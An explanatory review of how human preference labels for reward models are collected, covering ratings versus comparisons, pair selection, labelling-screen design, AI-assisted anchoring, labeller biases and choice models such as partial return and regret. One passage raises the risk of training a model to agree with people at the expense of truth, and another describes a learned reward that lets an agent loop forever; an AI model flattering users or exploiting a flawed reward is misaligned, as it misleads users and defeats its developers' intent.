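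Bansal and colleagues then trained one preference model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and human workers judged the chosen responses against those from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. When the workers compared responses, the comparison-trained model was clearly better, raising Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, while the ratings-trained model raised it to 39.2%. When the workers rated responses instead, the win rate rose by 5.0 points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 points with the comparison-trained one, a difference far too small to separate from chance.

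The pattern was clearer with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a smaller network as the preference model. The ratings-trained model won 47.7% to 42.0% when evaluated with ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when evaluated with comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also converted the ratings to pairs and trained both models on the same loss. Each model still won when evaluated in the format its labels were collected in, so a difference in losses doesn't explain the result. A team that evaluates in the format it trained on may therefore see a larger improvement than it would in another format.

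### How NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted ratings and comparisons of the same responses from the same people. Their vendor, Scale AI, gave each prompt and its two responses to three to five labellers. Each labeller first rated both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. She then chose one of seven options and wrote a justification. The options were "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in either direction, and "neither response is valid". Under the guidelines, instruction-following mattered most, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity, and labellers were to search the internet when unsure of a fact.

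The team left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and make labellers look harder at small differences. Some labellers still wrote in their justifications that the responses were equal. For each pair, the team took the three most similar answers, and it removed the 10% of tasks where these were more than two points apart. It then averaged the three answers and rounded to the nearest whole number, which could still produce a tie. For example, if two labellers thought response 1 slightly better and one thought response 2 slightly better, the average rounds to zero. The team discarded the pairs that rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the data, as too uncertain to train on. It also excluded "neither is valid" answers, leaving 7,118 pairs.

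The team measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept the three closest answers and dropped the widely spread tasks, and to 0.878 without the zeros. Much of this rise is automatic, because deleting disagreement increases agreement even among people who answer at random. The raw 0.489 is therefore a better guide to how well a new labeller would agree with an old one than 0.878, which measures how consistent the remaining labels are with one another.

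Before the team removed the zeros, labellers preferred response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and response 1 in 36.5%. The team suggests that stronger models may have written response 2 more often, or that labellers may have favoured whichever response they read last. Helpfulness ratings also favoured response 2, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but they don't show which explanation is right because they came from the same labellers as the preferences. Showing each pair in both orders would have separated the effect of order from that of quality.

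The ratings and preferences matched far better than in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. This is probably largely because labellers here rated both responses and then compared them in the same task, so they could keep their answers consistent, while Bansal and colleagues had separate groups rate and compare. Using the same labellers likely understates the effect of format, and using separate groups likely overstates it.

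When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up finer differences than a five-point scale. That is plausible, but labellers were told to prefer the shorter of two tied responses, so some of the 45.5% may be preferences between equally good responses.

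### Which pairs to show

A team also has to decide which responses labellers will compare. Labels are less reliable when the two responses are close in quality. If labellers prefer A to B 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2, the majority vote needs about 270 labels to have a 95% chance of being right. If they prefer A 90% of the time, three labels are enough.

Yet a gap takes the fewest labels to measure when the pair is close. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, estimating a gap near 0 to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels, while a gap near 3 takes about 2,200 because labellers rarely choose the worse response. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds on this idea with a method that queries near-ties, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous pairs, and proves a bound on how many labels the method needs. The argument relies on undecided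 labellers behaving as the choice model assumes, because if they click by habit, more labels on close pairs will mostly measure that habit.

Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of the data that determine how quickly a reward model learns to order responses correctly. One is the *margin*, the size of the true score gap between two responses. The order still comes out right if the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself, so a wider gap tolerates a larger error.

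*Connectivity* measures how well the comparisons link the responses that the preference model must score. Suppose there are six responses, A to F, and labellers compare only neighbours (A with B, B with C and so on), ten times each. Estimating the gap in score between A and F then means adding up five uncertain gaps. If all the gaps are close to zero, the standard error of the total is 1.41. Adding ten direct comparisons of A with F reduces it to 0.58. It also improves the estimates for most other pairs, because two chains of comparisons now link any two responses. If labellers never compared any of A, B and C with any of D, E and F, the data could not determine the gap between the two groups.

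When each response appears in only one pair, the links have to run through features that responses share. Pukdee and colleagues' definition covers this case. Under it, connectivity is low if two scoring functions can differ on the responses of interest but be nearly the same on the pairs in the dataset, because the data can barely distinguish them. For example, if the two responses in every pair had the same length, the comparisons would contain no direct evidence about length. The preference model could then learn to reward either long responses or short ones, and best-of-n would select for whichever it rewarded.

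Pukdee and colleagues combine the two properties in one bound. If the network can represent the true scores, then with high probability

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D·C/(k²λ),

where accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model puts in the right order, λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C depends on the flexibility of the network and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The bound holds for every positive k, so the best k gives the strongest guarantee. Doubling the connectivity halves the second term, as does halving C.

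Their synthetic experiments are broadly consistent with this. Widening the smallest gaps without changing the order of the responses raised accuracy, mostly when comparisons were scarce. Rejected responses that were far too easy or far too hard lowered connectivity, and accuracy tended to be poor when connectivity was low. But high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and improving it didn't help when the gaps were tiny.

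They also trained simple preference models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested each model on pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions and responses. The margins in the table are the average gaps these models produced.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues' comparisons) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
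| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and they differ in many other ways. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt, and another preference model supplied the test labels. The results offer limited practical guidance too, because a team doesn't know the true gaps in advance, and Pukdee and colleagues say it is still unclear how to raise connectivity in practice. Their results do fit Lambert's advice to collect comparisons of responses from the model family being trained, since the preference model will have to score those responses.

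### Adaptive pairing

A team can use the labels collected so far to choose which pairs to label next, instead of fixing them all in advance. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) found that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs worked much less well when labels were scarce. Its best alternative combined the pairing method of Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar records, with an estimate of how much information each comparison would add. *HumorRank* (2026) uses Swiss pairing to rank language models by how funny they are. By its formula, three rounds among 32 competitors take 48 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 496. But each competitor must play several times, so a tournament works better for a few responses that labellers judge repeatedly than for a large dataset in which each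 response appears once.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader comparison of selection rules in the usual setting of one pair per prompt. Thirty open models wrote responses to each prompt. A set of small networks predicted each response's score, and the spread of their predictions measured their uncertainty. A selection rule then picked two responses, a judge chose between them, and the networks were retrained on the result before the next batch. The rules included picking at random, picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome, and picking two responses that both seemed likely to be the best. Two new rules instead picked responses whose scores were likely to be far apart. One drew a plausible score for every response from the networks' predictions and paired the highest with the lowest.

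The wide-gap rules did best overall, both for training preference models and for training language models directly on the comparisons. They needed as little as a sixth of the labels to match or beat datasets that used fixed rules. This result is compatible with the case for near-ties because the two approaches have different goals. Near-ties are efficient for measuring a gap when the choice model is right, while wide gaps give labels that are more likely to be correct and train the network on responses that clearly differ.

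These experiments used a large language model as the judge, so they don't establish how much human labelling the method would save. Easy pairs may also become less useful as the policy improves, because more of its responses will be good and the preference model will have to distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues note that many selection methods rely on local approximations to the preference model, and that the theory of how good these are for deep networks is incomplete. They also describe methods that choose the labeller as well as the pair.

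Adaptive pairing also affects what the standard objective learns. If preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, a rule that favours pairs with wide gaps will make the model fit them at the expense of close pairs, because frequent pairs count for more. Held-out accuracy on the selected pairs will also look better because they are easier. Setting aside some randomly chosen pairs for testing avoids this inflation.

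## Building the labelling screen

Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science because researchers haven't closely studied how small changes affect users. For example, he says users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. If a labelling screen prints each response as the model writes it, speed may therefore influence the labeller's choice, and the dataset will contain no record of that. Showing both finished responses at once avoids this problem.

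### Three screens, part by part

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a chat window as their labelling screen. The labeller talks to the model and chooses between two candidate replies that appear at the bottom. She can also add notes and rate the whole conversation.

The labeller wrote the prompt herself and can see the earlier turns, so she can easily notice a reply that misreads her question or contradicts something the model said before. She is less likely to notice a reply that repeats her own mistake. Lambert, crediting John Schulman, asks whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the responses, to avoid training the model to agree with people at the expense of the truth. Using a second person is awkward in a live conversation, because the writer can't continue until that person has chosen. The overall rating can capture faults that build up over several turns,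 but the standard objective doesn't use it.

Chat products sometimes show an ordinary user two responses side by side and ask which is better. The user has a real need and knows what would meet it, but she has no training and no particular reason to read both responses to the end. In this layout, she can see differences in length and formatting at a glance, but finding a factual error takes work. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT example in which the two responses are very close in content, so the user's choice is weak evidence of quality.

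Side-by-side layouts also hide faults that both responses share. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) had people mark whether messages written by AI agents leaked private information or left out something relevant. The labellers saw two messages and a summary of the situation, but not the long record of emails, calendar entries and other data that the agent had read. They mostly marked an omission when the other message contained the missing detail, so they had little chance of noticing a detail that both messages left out.

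*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate screen from RedNote, a Chinese social platform where a language model answers search queries using retrieved posts and web pages. The screen shows the query, the candidate answers, the retrieved posts and the model's own analysis of what the user wants. Labellers first score each answer separately on constraints such as factual grounding, safety and format. They then compare the answers side by side and rank them overall.

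One of the paper's examples shows why the separate check is useful. A user asks about tumour-like bumps on a succulent's leaves, and both answers diagnose anthracnose. One correctly calls it a fungal disease and suggests fungicides. The other calls it bacterial and recommends an antibiotic, which won't work. Both are fluent and well organized, and both cite the same retrieved document. A labeller asked only which answer is better might well choose on style, but having to score factual grounding gives them a reason to open the document.

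With this layout, labellers pay less attention to faults that aren't on the list of constraints, and those who have just marked an answer down are likely to rank it lower to stay consistent. If the screen shows the model's analysis of the query and the model misunderstood the user, the labeller may adopt the same misunderstanding. Wu and colleagues used these labels to calibrate language-model judges, and their tests compare complete reward systems, so the results don't isolate the effect of the screen.

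### What labellers can look up

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) most clearly measures the value of extra material on the screen. *Rufus-Air* later used the open preference model from this paper. The team started from a seed model trained on a filtered public dataset. The same labellers then judged three sets of pairs, each with a different amount of help, and the team trained a model with each set of labels.

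| What labellers had | Average benchmark score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| (Seed model, no new labels) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Task attributes and guidelines as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the attributes for each pair: the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good answer, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Under the full protocol, labellers had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult AI assistants, but they could not rely on them entirely and had to make the final judgement themselves.

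The three sets contained different pairs so that labellers couldn't remember their earlier answers. The team matched the sets on task type, objectivity and controversy, and checked the match by training a model on each set before the labelling. The models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from the bare screen is too small to distinguish from differences between the sets. The 0.7-point difference between the bare screen and the one with attributes is only just larger than 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is much harder to explain by differences between the sets.

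It is less clear which part of the full protocol produced that gain, because search, code execution, AI assistants and stricter rules were all introduced together. The AI tools alone seem unlikely to explain it, since in a separate ablation in the same paper, filtering the data with language models and no human guidance raised the score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. If the labellers went through the three conditions in order, practice could also have improved the results in the last one.

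Several of the benchmarks test whether a preference model favours the correct answer, so a model trained on labels made with a search engine should do well on them. The experiment is good evidence that looking things up makes labels more accurate, but it doesn't show that the full protocol would help as much with tone or humour, where there is nothing to look up.

### AI help and anchoring

An AI assistant can find an error that a labeller missed. It can also *anchor* her, so that she starts from its assessment and doesn't adjust far enough. The preference model then learns partly from the AI assistant's assessment, which has been recorded as a human judgement.

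Tamber and colleagues dealt with this by showing the AI's help only after the labeller has submitted her own answers. She first marks leaks and omissions, states her preference and writes an explanation. The screen then reveals an AI-generated comparison of the two messages, and she may revise anything before saving. The comparison lists the facts in each message and shows which appear in only one. The team didn't ask the model to judge privacy or relevance, and a notice tells labellers that the analysis may be wrong and that they are "encouraged to disagree".

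This protects the first answer completely but the revised answer only partly, because a list of facts can still steer a labeller through what it includes and leaves out. Storing both answers is therefore useful, since the revisions give a rough measure of the assistant's influence. Some people would change their minds on any second look, and a team can estimate that share by asking a random group of labellers to reconsider without showing them the analysis.

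Wu and colleagues instead used two groups of labellers. A blind group scored responses from the query and answer alone, while an assisted group also saw the reward system's reasoning and its citations. Where the two groups disagreed, senior experts decided. This keeps the blind group's scores free of AI influence, but it takes twice as many labellers, and some of the disagreements will be ordinary ones that any two people might have.

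Experiments on other tasks suggest that the risk is real and depends on the quality of the advice. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), people made a numerical prediction, saw an AI's recommendation and then revised their answer. The recommendations reduced errors significantly only when the AI was good. People whose first answers were further off also revised them more (a correlation of 0.31). The first experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that a biased AI changed how people classified items. A labelling team could copy the design of the second, which randomly split 199 people into assisted and unassisted groups to test, among other things, whether the influence lasted once the AI was gone.

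Those tasks had right answers, so the researchers could tell good influence from bad, but a preference between two decent poems can't be checked that way. A team can partly address this by including some pairs with a verifiable answer and counting how often the assistant moves labellers toward or away from that answer.

Automatic warnings can steer labellers too. The *PrivacyAlign* screen warned labellers who preferred the only message they had marked as leaking, or who chose a tie after marking the two messages differently. This catches slips, but it also puts pressure on labellers to change their answer when they have decided that the leak is trivial and the message is more useful overall. They could dismiss the warning, and it would be useful to record how often they did.

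### Order and length

Position effects among human labellers look small in the available evidence. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two responses swapped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Some of the changed verdicts reflect ordinary inconsistency, so the effect of position is probably smaller still. Wang and colleagues found a 5.1-point skew toward the second response, which would equal a score gap of about 0.13 if position explained all of it.

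Shuffling the sides is still worth doing, but it only turns position bias into noise. Suppose labellers would choose response A 80% of the time on its merits, but in one comparison out of ten they pick their favourite side regardless of the responses. With the sides shuffled, they choose A 77% of the time, and the fitted score gap falls from 1.39 to 1.21.

To measure order bias in people, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) made 15 pairs of model outputs for each instruction, added the same 15 in reverse order, and counted how often each person's choices showed the bias. It used the same judgements to count how often people preferred the longer or the shorter response.

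That second count is harder to interpret because longer responses are sometimes better, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. A cleaner test is to take one response, add a paragraph that repeats its content, and randomly show labellers either the original or the padded version alongside the same alternative response. If the padded version wins more often, labellers are rewarding length itself.

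We didn't search for experiments on response length, time limits or fatigue among preference labellers, so our advice on all three rests on reasoning and related evidence. A team should test it on its own labellers.

### Time and fatigue

In laboratory reasoning tasks, time limits make people more likely to give the intuitive answer when it differs from the one they would reach with more thought. Something similar could easily happen on a labelling screen, because labellers notice a confident tone and tidy formatting sooner than a mistake in the fourth paragraph. Lambert lists prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response influences the choice too much, among the known problems with preference data. Time pressure would probably make this bias worse, as would a small text box that labellers have to scroll.

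A minimum time is a gentler control than a maximum. Tamber and colleagues showed a warning when someone tried to save an item in under 90 seconds, and later removed clearly rushed work. The minimum should depend on the length of the responses. At 240 words a minute, a labeller can read two 180-word responses once in 90 seconds. Two 600-word responses take five minutes, so a labeller could skip most of the text and never see the warning. Even a minimum that depends on length doesn't guarantee reading, since people can wait before saving.

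Tamber and colleagues gave each person only six items, having reduced the workload after small pilot studies to limit fatigue. The drawback is that 599 people contributed to a dataset of 1,350 pairs, and six answers are too few to estimate anyone's habits. Projects with long sessions can check for fatigue by giving each labeller the pairs in a different random order. The early and late pairs are then equally difficult on average, so a fall in accuracy on known-answer pairs, or a rise in clicks on one side, suggests tiredness or boredom rather than harder material.

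### Knowing that the answers train an AI

Paid labellers may answer differently because they know what their answers are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, playing for $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI that makes proposals. Those participants changed their choices to teach it to be fair, even when they couldn't benefit from the training. The change persisted when they played again, knowing that their answers would no longer train anything.

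*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), a follow-up paper, examines whether people do this deliberately. In its three experiments, participants would have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers, but people training an AI rejected them anyway. The researchers interpret this as a sign of intuition more than calculation.

The effect may not be the same size in preference labelling, because rejecting an insulting offer is very different from choosing between two explanations of a tax form, but its direction is plausible. A labeller who is thinking about training may choose the response she believes an AI *should* give, even if she would personally have found the other one more useful. The developer may want this for questions about safety but not for a request for a rude limerick. Paid labellers and product users could also choose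 differently for reasons unrelated to taste. Hiding the purpose from labellers would be hard to justify, but a team can vary how prominently the screen mentions it.

### Testing a change to the screen

Suppose a team wants to know whether to add a panel of search results. Comparing last month's labels with this month's won't answer the question, because the prompts, the policy and the labellers may all have changed too. A controlled test has these steps:

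1. Draw a random sample of the pairs that the preference model needs to learn from, and use the same pairs on both screens, with the order of responses shuffled. Add some pairs with a known answer and some with a padded response.
2. Randomly assign labellers to three groups of equal size, two on the old screen and one on the new. Keep the instructions and training the same, and don't let anyone switch, because a labeller who has got used to checking facts may go on doing so without the panel.
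3. Compare the labels. The two groups on the old screen show how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed. Then look at accuracy on the known answers, the share of clicks for the longer response and for each side, and the time taken.
4. Train a preference model on each group's labels, from the same starting weights and with the same settings, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
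5. Test every model on new prompts, using the labels from both screens and also the judgements of an independent panel with plenty of time and every tool it needs.

Random assignment is what makes it possible to reuse the pairs, which avoids the mismatched sets that complicate the results from Liu and colleagues.

A comparison between two labelling screens is more precise when the same number of labels comes from more people. Suppose 20 people on each screen judge 100 pairs each, and the team compares how often they choose the longer response. If all 2,000 labels per screen were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 percentage points. But some people choose the longer response more often than others. If individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 3.5 points. Getting the same 2,000 labels from 50 people who judge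 40 pairs each reduces it to about 2.5 points.

The independent panel is needed because each model will tend to do best on labels like its own, as Bansal and colleagues found with ratings and comparisons. If the old-screen model scores 70% on old-screen labels and 64% on new ones, while the new-screen model scores 66% and 72%, these scores don't show which screen is better. A higher score on a screen's own labels can even be a bad sign, because a bias that all the labellers share makes their choices easier to predict.

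The comparison should account for cost too. If the search panel raises the time per pair from two minutes to six, the same budget buys a third as many labels. The team should therefore also train a model on a random third of the new-screen labels and check whether it still beats the model trained on all the old-screen labels.

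## Matching the question to the assumed choice model

A labeller can read both options carefully and still answer a different question from the one the loss assumes. This is mostly a problem for behaviour with several steps, such as a clip of a robot moving or a few turns of a conversation. A labeller who says one clip is better may mean that the robot earned more reward, made better decisions, or ended up in a better position. Christiano and colleagues' method assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip, and most later work has kept that assumption.

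*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where judging clips by their summed reward seems wrong. One clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car escapes the same kind of crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only damage in either clip, so adding up the rewards favours the car that is about to crash.

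### Three formulas

At each step t, the robot or vehicle is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. Let V*(s) be the total reward it can expect from state s onwards with the best possible decisions, and let Q*(s, a) be the same total if it has to take action a first. For a clip that starts in state s₀ and finishes in state s_end, a labeller might judge:

- *partial return*, the reward collected in the clip: Σ r_t
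- *regret*, the expected reward lost through poor decisions: Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]
- *change in expected return*, the reward collected plus any improvement in prospects: Σ r_t + V*(s_end) − V*(s₀)

In each choice model, the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is σ(A's total − B's total), where σ is the sigmoid function. For regret, the sign is reversed because less regret is better.

If every action has a predictable result, Q*(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + V*(s_t+1). The values of the states in between then cancel, so regret is the negative of the change in expected return, and these two models predict the same choices. Partial return also predicts the same choices if, in addition, both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because no reward remains after the end and the shared starting value cancels.

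Suppose a delivery van is 10 moves from its goal. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, each coin adds 1 and can be collected once, and reaching the goal adds 50. The best possible total is therefore 40. The labeller compares two paths of three moves each. One heads away from the goal and collects two coins, and the other heads straight for the goal.

| | Coin path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
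| Reward collected | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 13 | 7 |
| Best total still possible | −1 + 37 = 36 | −3 + 43 = 40 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |
| Share of choices, by partial return | 88% | 12% |
| Share of choices, by regret | 2% | 98% |

The two choice models make nearly opposite predictions. If a labeller picks the direct path and the loss assumes she chose by partial return, training will push the reward model towards giving coins little value or rewarding movement towards the goal for its own sake.

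The regret and change-in-expected-return models can make different predictions when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is the right decision. When a labeller compares a clip of the gamble losing with a clip of the safe action, the regret model predicts that she prefers the losing gamble 62% of the time. The change-in-expected-return model predicts that she almost always prefers the safe action, because it left the player 10 better off than the lost gamble did.

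### Which formula fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on a similar van game, with a 10-by-10 grid, roadblocks, and sheep that cost 50 and ended the trip. They taught the rewards to Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as dollar amounts and let them drive the van. Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 workers.

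The average loss on judgements held out from fitting was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for a coin toss. Among pairs with the same difference in reward collected, workers still tended to choose the path that had improved the van's position more, which partial return can't explain.

This is good evidence against partial return in a game where people know the rewards and have to maximise profit, but weaker evidence about how people judge behaviour when nobody has told them what counts as good. The regret model also assumes that labellers can recognise a good decision, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where labellers lack expertise.

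The researchers then used each formula to learn a reward function from the workers' choices. With large training sets, both led to near-optimal driving, but with small ones, regret did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve partial return's results, and without that batch, partial return led to worse driving than random moves.

The fitted scores include an arbitrary constant, which matters when a policy can collect rewards over any number of steps. Adding 2 to the reward for every move raises the total for each three-move path by 6, so no predicted choice changes. But a move with a reward of -1 now has a reward of +1, and the best policy is to drive around forever without reaching the goal. Pairs in which one path finishes early can determine the constant, because it is added fewer times to the shorter path.

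### When the formula is wrong but training still works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods built on partial return have worked even if people judge by regret. The loss has the same form in both cases, a sigmoid of the difference between two sums, so training on regret-based choices fits the *optimal advantage*, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which the developer then uses as a reward.

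In the van example, the optimal advantage is 0 for a move towards the goal, −1 for a move away that collects a coin, and −2 for a move away that doesn't. If these values are used as the reward, the direct route is still best. Learning is also easy, because the best move has the highest immediate reward. Knox and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same as long as the best action in every state scores exactly 0.

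Fitted values don't meet that condition exactly. Suppose training adds 1.5 to every move. A move towards the goal then gets a reward of 1.5 and a move back gets -0.5, so each round trip gains 1, and the agent can keep driving back and forth indefinitely. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the second stage and taking whichever action has the highest fitted advantage. The constant then has no effect, because it is the same for every action.

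### Training people to fit the formula

A team could instead keep the formula and change how labellers answer. Keeping partial return would be convenient, because fitting regret requires estimating the best possible future under every reward function that training tries. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested three ways of changing people's answers with the van game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught everyone the rewards and randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards one formula.

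The simplest method displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it. The labellers weren't told to use the numbers, and every group answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" Real projects can't copy this because they don't know the true reward, so the researchers present it as a proof of concept.

The second method was to train labellers to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks paths by regret when they start in the same place. Labellers practised on sets of six pairs with feedback, and the final question was directly about the quantity they had learned. Sessions with this training took about twice as long as those without it.

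The third method changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers chose these wordings by a vote among themselves.

They also ran two follow-ups. One trained people on the van game and then had them judge paths in a spaceship game with different rewards. The other added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that regret and the change in expected return were no longer equivalent. For the latter, the question was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

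In the table, "match" is the share of labellers' choices that agreed with the target formula, first in the control group and then in the steered group. The significance column refers to a test of how well the formula's predicted probabilities fitted the choices. The last column compares the driving produced by the steered group's learned rewards with the control group's.

| Method | Target | People (steered/control) | Match | Significant shift? | Learned reward |
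|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Display | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes, p < 0.01 | Better |
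| Training, new game | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes, p < 0.05 | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No | Mixed |

The control groups support the 2022 result. In all four experiments without tunnels, regret matched the control groups' choices 7 to 15 points better than partial return did. This also left less room to move people towards regret.

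Showing people the numbers and training them both had large effects on their choices. Changing the question had a much smaller effect, and only the partial-return wording produced a significant shift towards its target. In the tunnel experiment, the wording meant to shift choices towards the change in expected return significantly shifted them towards regret instead. A team that rewrites its question should therefore first check how labellers interpret it.

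The tests treat each judgement as a separate observation, so with groups this small, the p-values overstate the evidence. If the judgements are independent, the 10.4-point rise in matches for the partial-return question has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If participants' match rates varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be nearly 6 points, and the rise could plausibly be due to chance.

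Uneven exclusions in the training experiment add to the uncertainty. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed and replaced 9 of 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The final groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

The display experiment had many more people, but its groups judged different mixes of pairs. A second batch of labellers, 25 in the partial-return group and 8 in the control group, judged pairs in which one path finished early. Such pairs made up 46% of the partial-return group's data and 21% of the control group's. These pairs determine the constant, so some of the improvement in the learned reward may have come from the choice of pairs.

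### Two failures

Training people towards partial return made their choices fit the formula much better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training methods improved the learned rewards, but they list this one as a failure in their summary of results. They attribute the worse driving to the missing constant. For this experiment they had mostly sampled moves at random, to be more realistic, and the data had too few of the early finishes that partial return needs.

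To check this explanation, they added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the goal early, labelled according to the partial-return formula. Learning with partial return then improved for every group and every size of training set, which supports the explanation at least in part. It also means that a team can make its labels agree better with its choice model and still get a worse policy if the pairs lack the information the model needs.

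Regret training shifted choices in the van game but not in the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret-trained group found it harder to focus than the partial-return group, but their average rating was only 2.4, where 7 meant "very difficult". They also rated themselves worse at calculating the quantity they were taught (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7), so the difficulty of the calculation seems a more likely cause than fatigue. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, since the control groups already came close to it without any calculation.

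In the spaceship game, the rewards learned from the regret-trained group were better than the control group's, even though the regret-trained group's choices fitted the regret model no better. The paper doesn't explain this. With ten people per group, the difference may be due to who was in each.

### Labellers who disregard the number

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a different experience with displaying the return. Five volunteers compared animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with each clip's total reward shown on screen as a reference for close calls. The paper reports that in comparisons like the one it illustrates, most labellers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy or indirect.

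Cao and colleagues give no counts and had no comparison group that worked without the numbers, so this is little more than an anecdote. But the difference from the van game makes sense. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had taught their labellers that the score was the goal. The robotics volunteers knew that the task was to open a window, and the score was an engineer's formula for progress on it. People may follow a displayed number when they accept it as the aim and overrule it when they can see something it leaves out. In that case their disagreement is useful, and it would be lost if the screen pushed them to follow the number.

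### Does this distort people's preferences?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that teaching people how to answer changes only how they use their underlying reward function, not the function itself, so learning from their answers is not circular. For example, someone can correctly say that the coin path has the higher score so far and that the direct path reflects better decisions, without changing their mind about what coins or the goal are worth.

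When steering worked in the games without tunnels, each formula best fitted the choices of the group steered towards it. This suggests that the training did not simply teach people more about the rewards. If it had, the choices of the better-taught group should have fitted both formulas better.

This is a reasonable defence for the van game, but the experiments can't show that it holds elsewhere. The researchers supplied the rewards, so they knew what the labellers were meant to value. A developer collecting real preferences doesn't know this, and labellers may not have a settled view before someone asks them.

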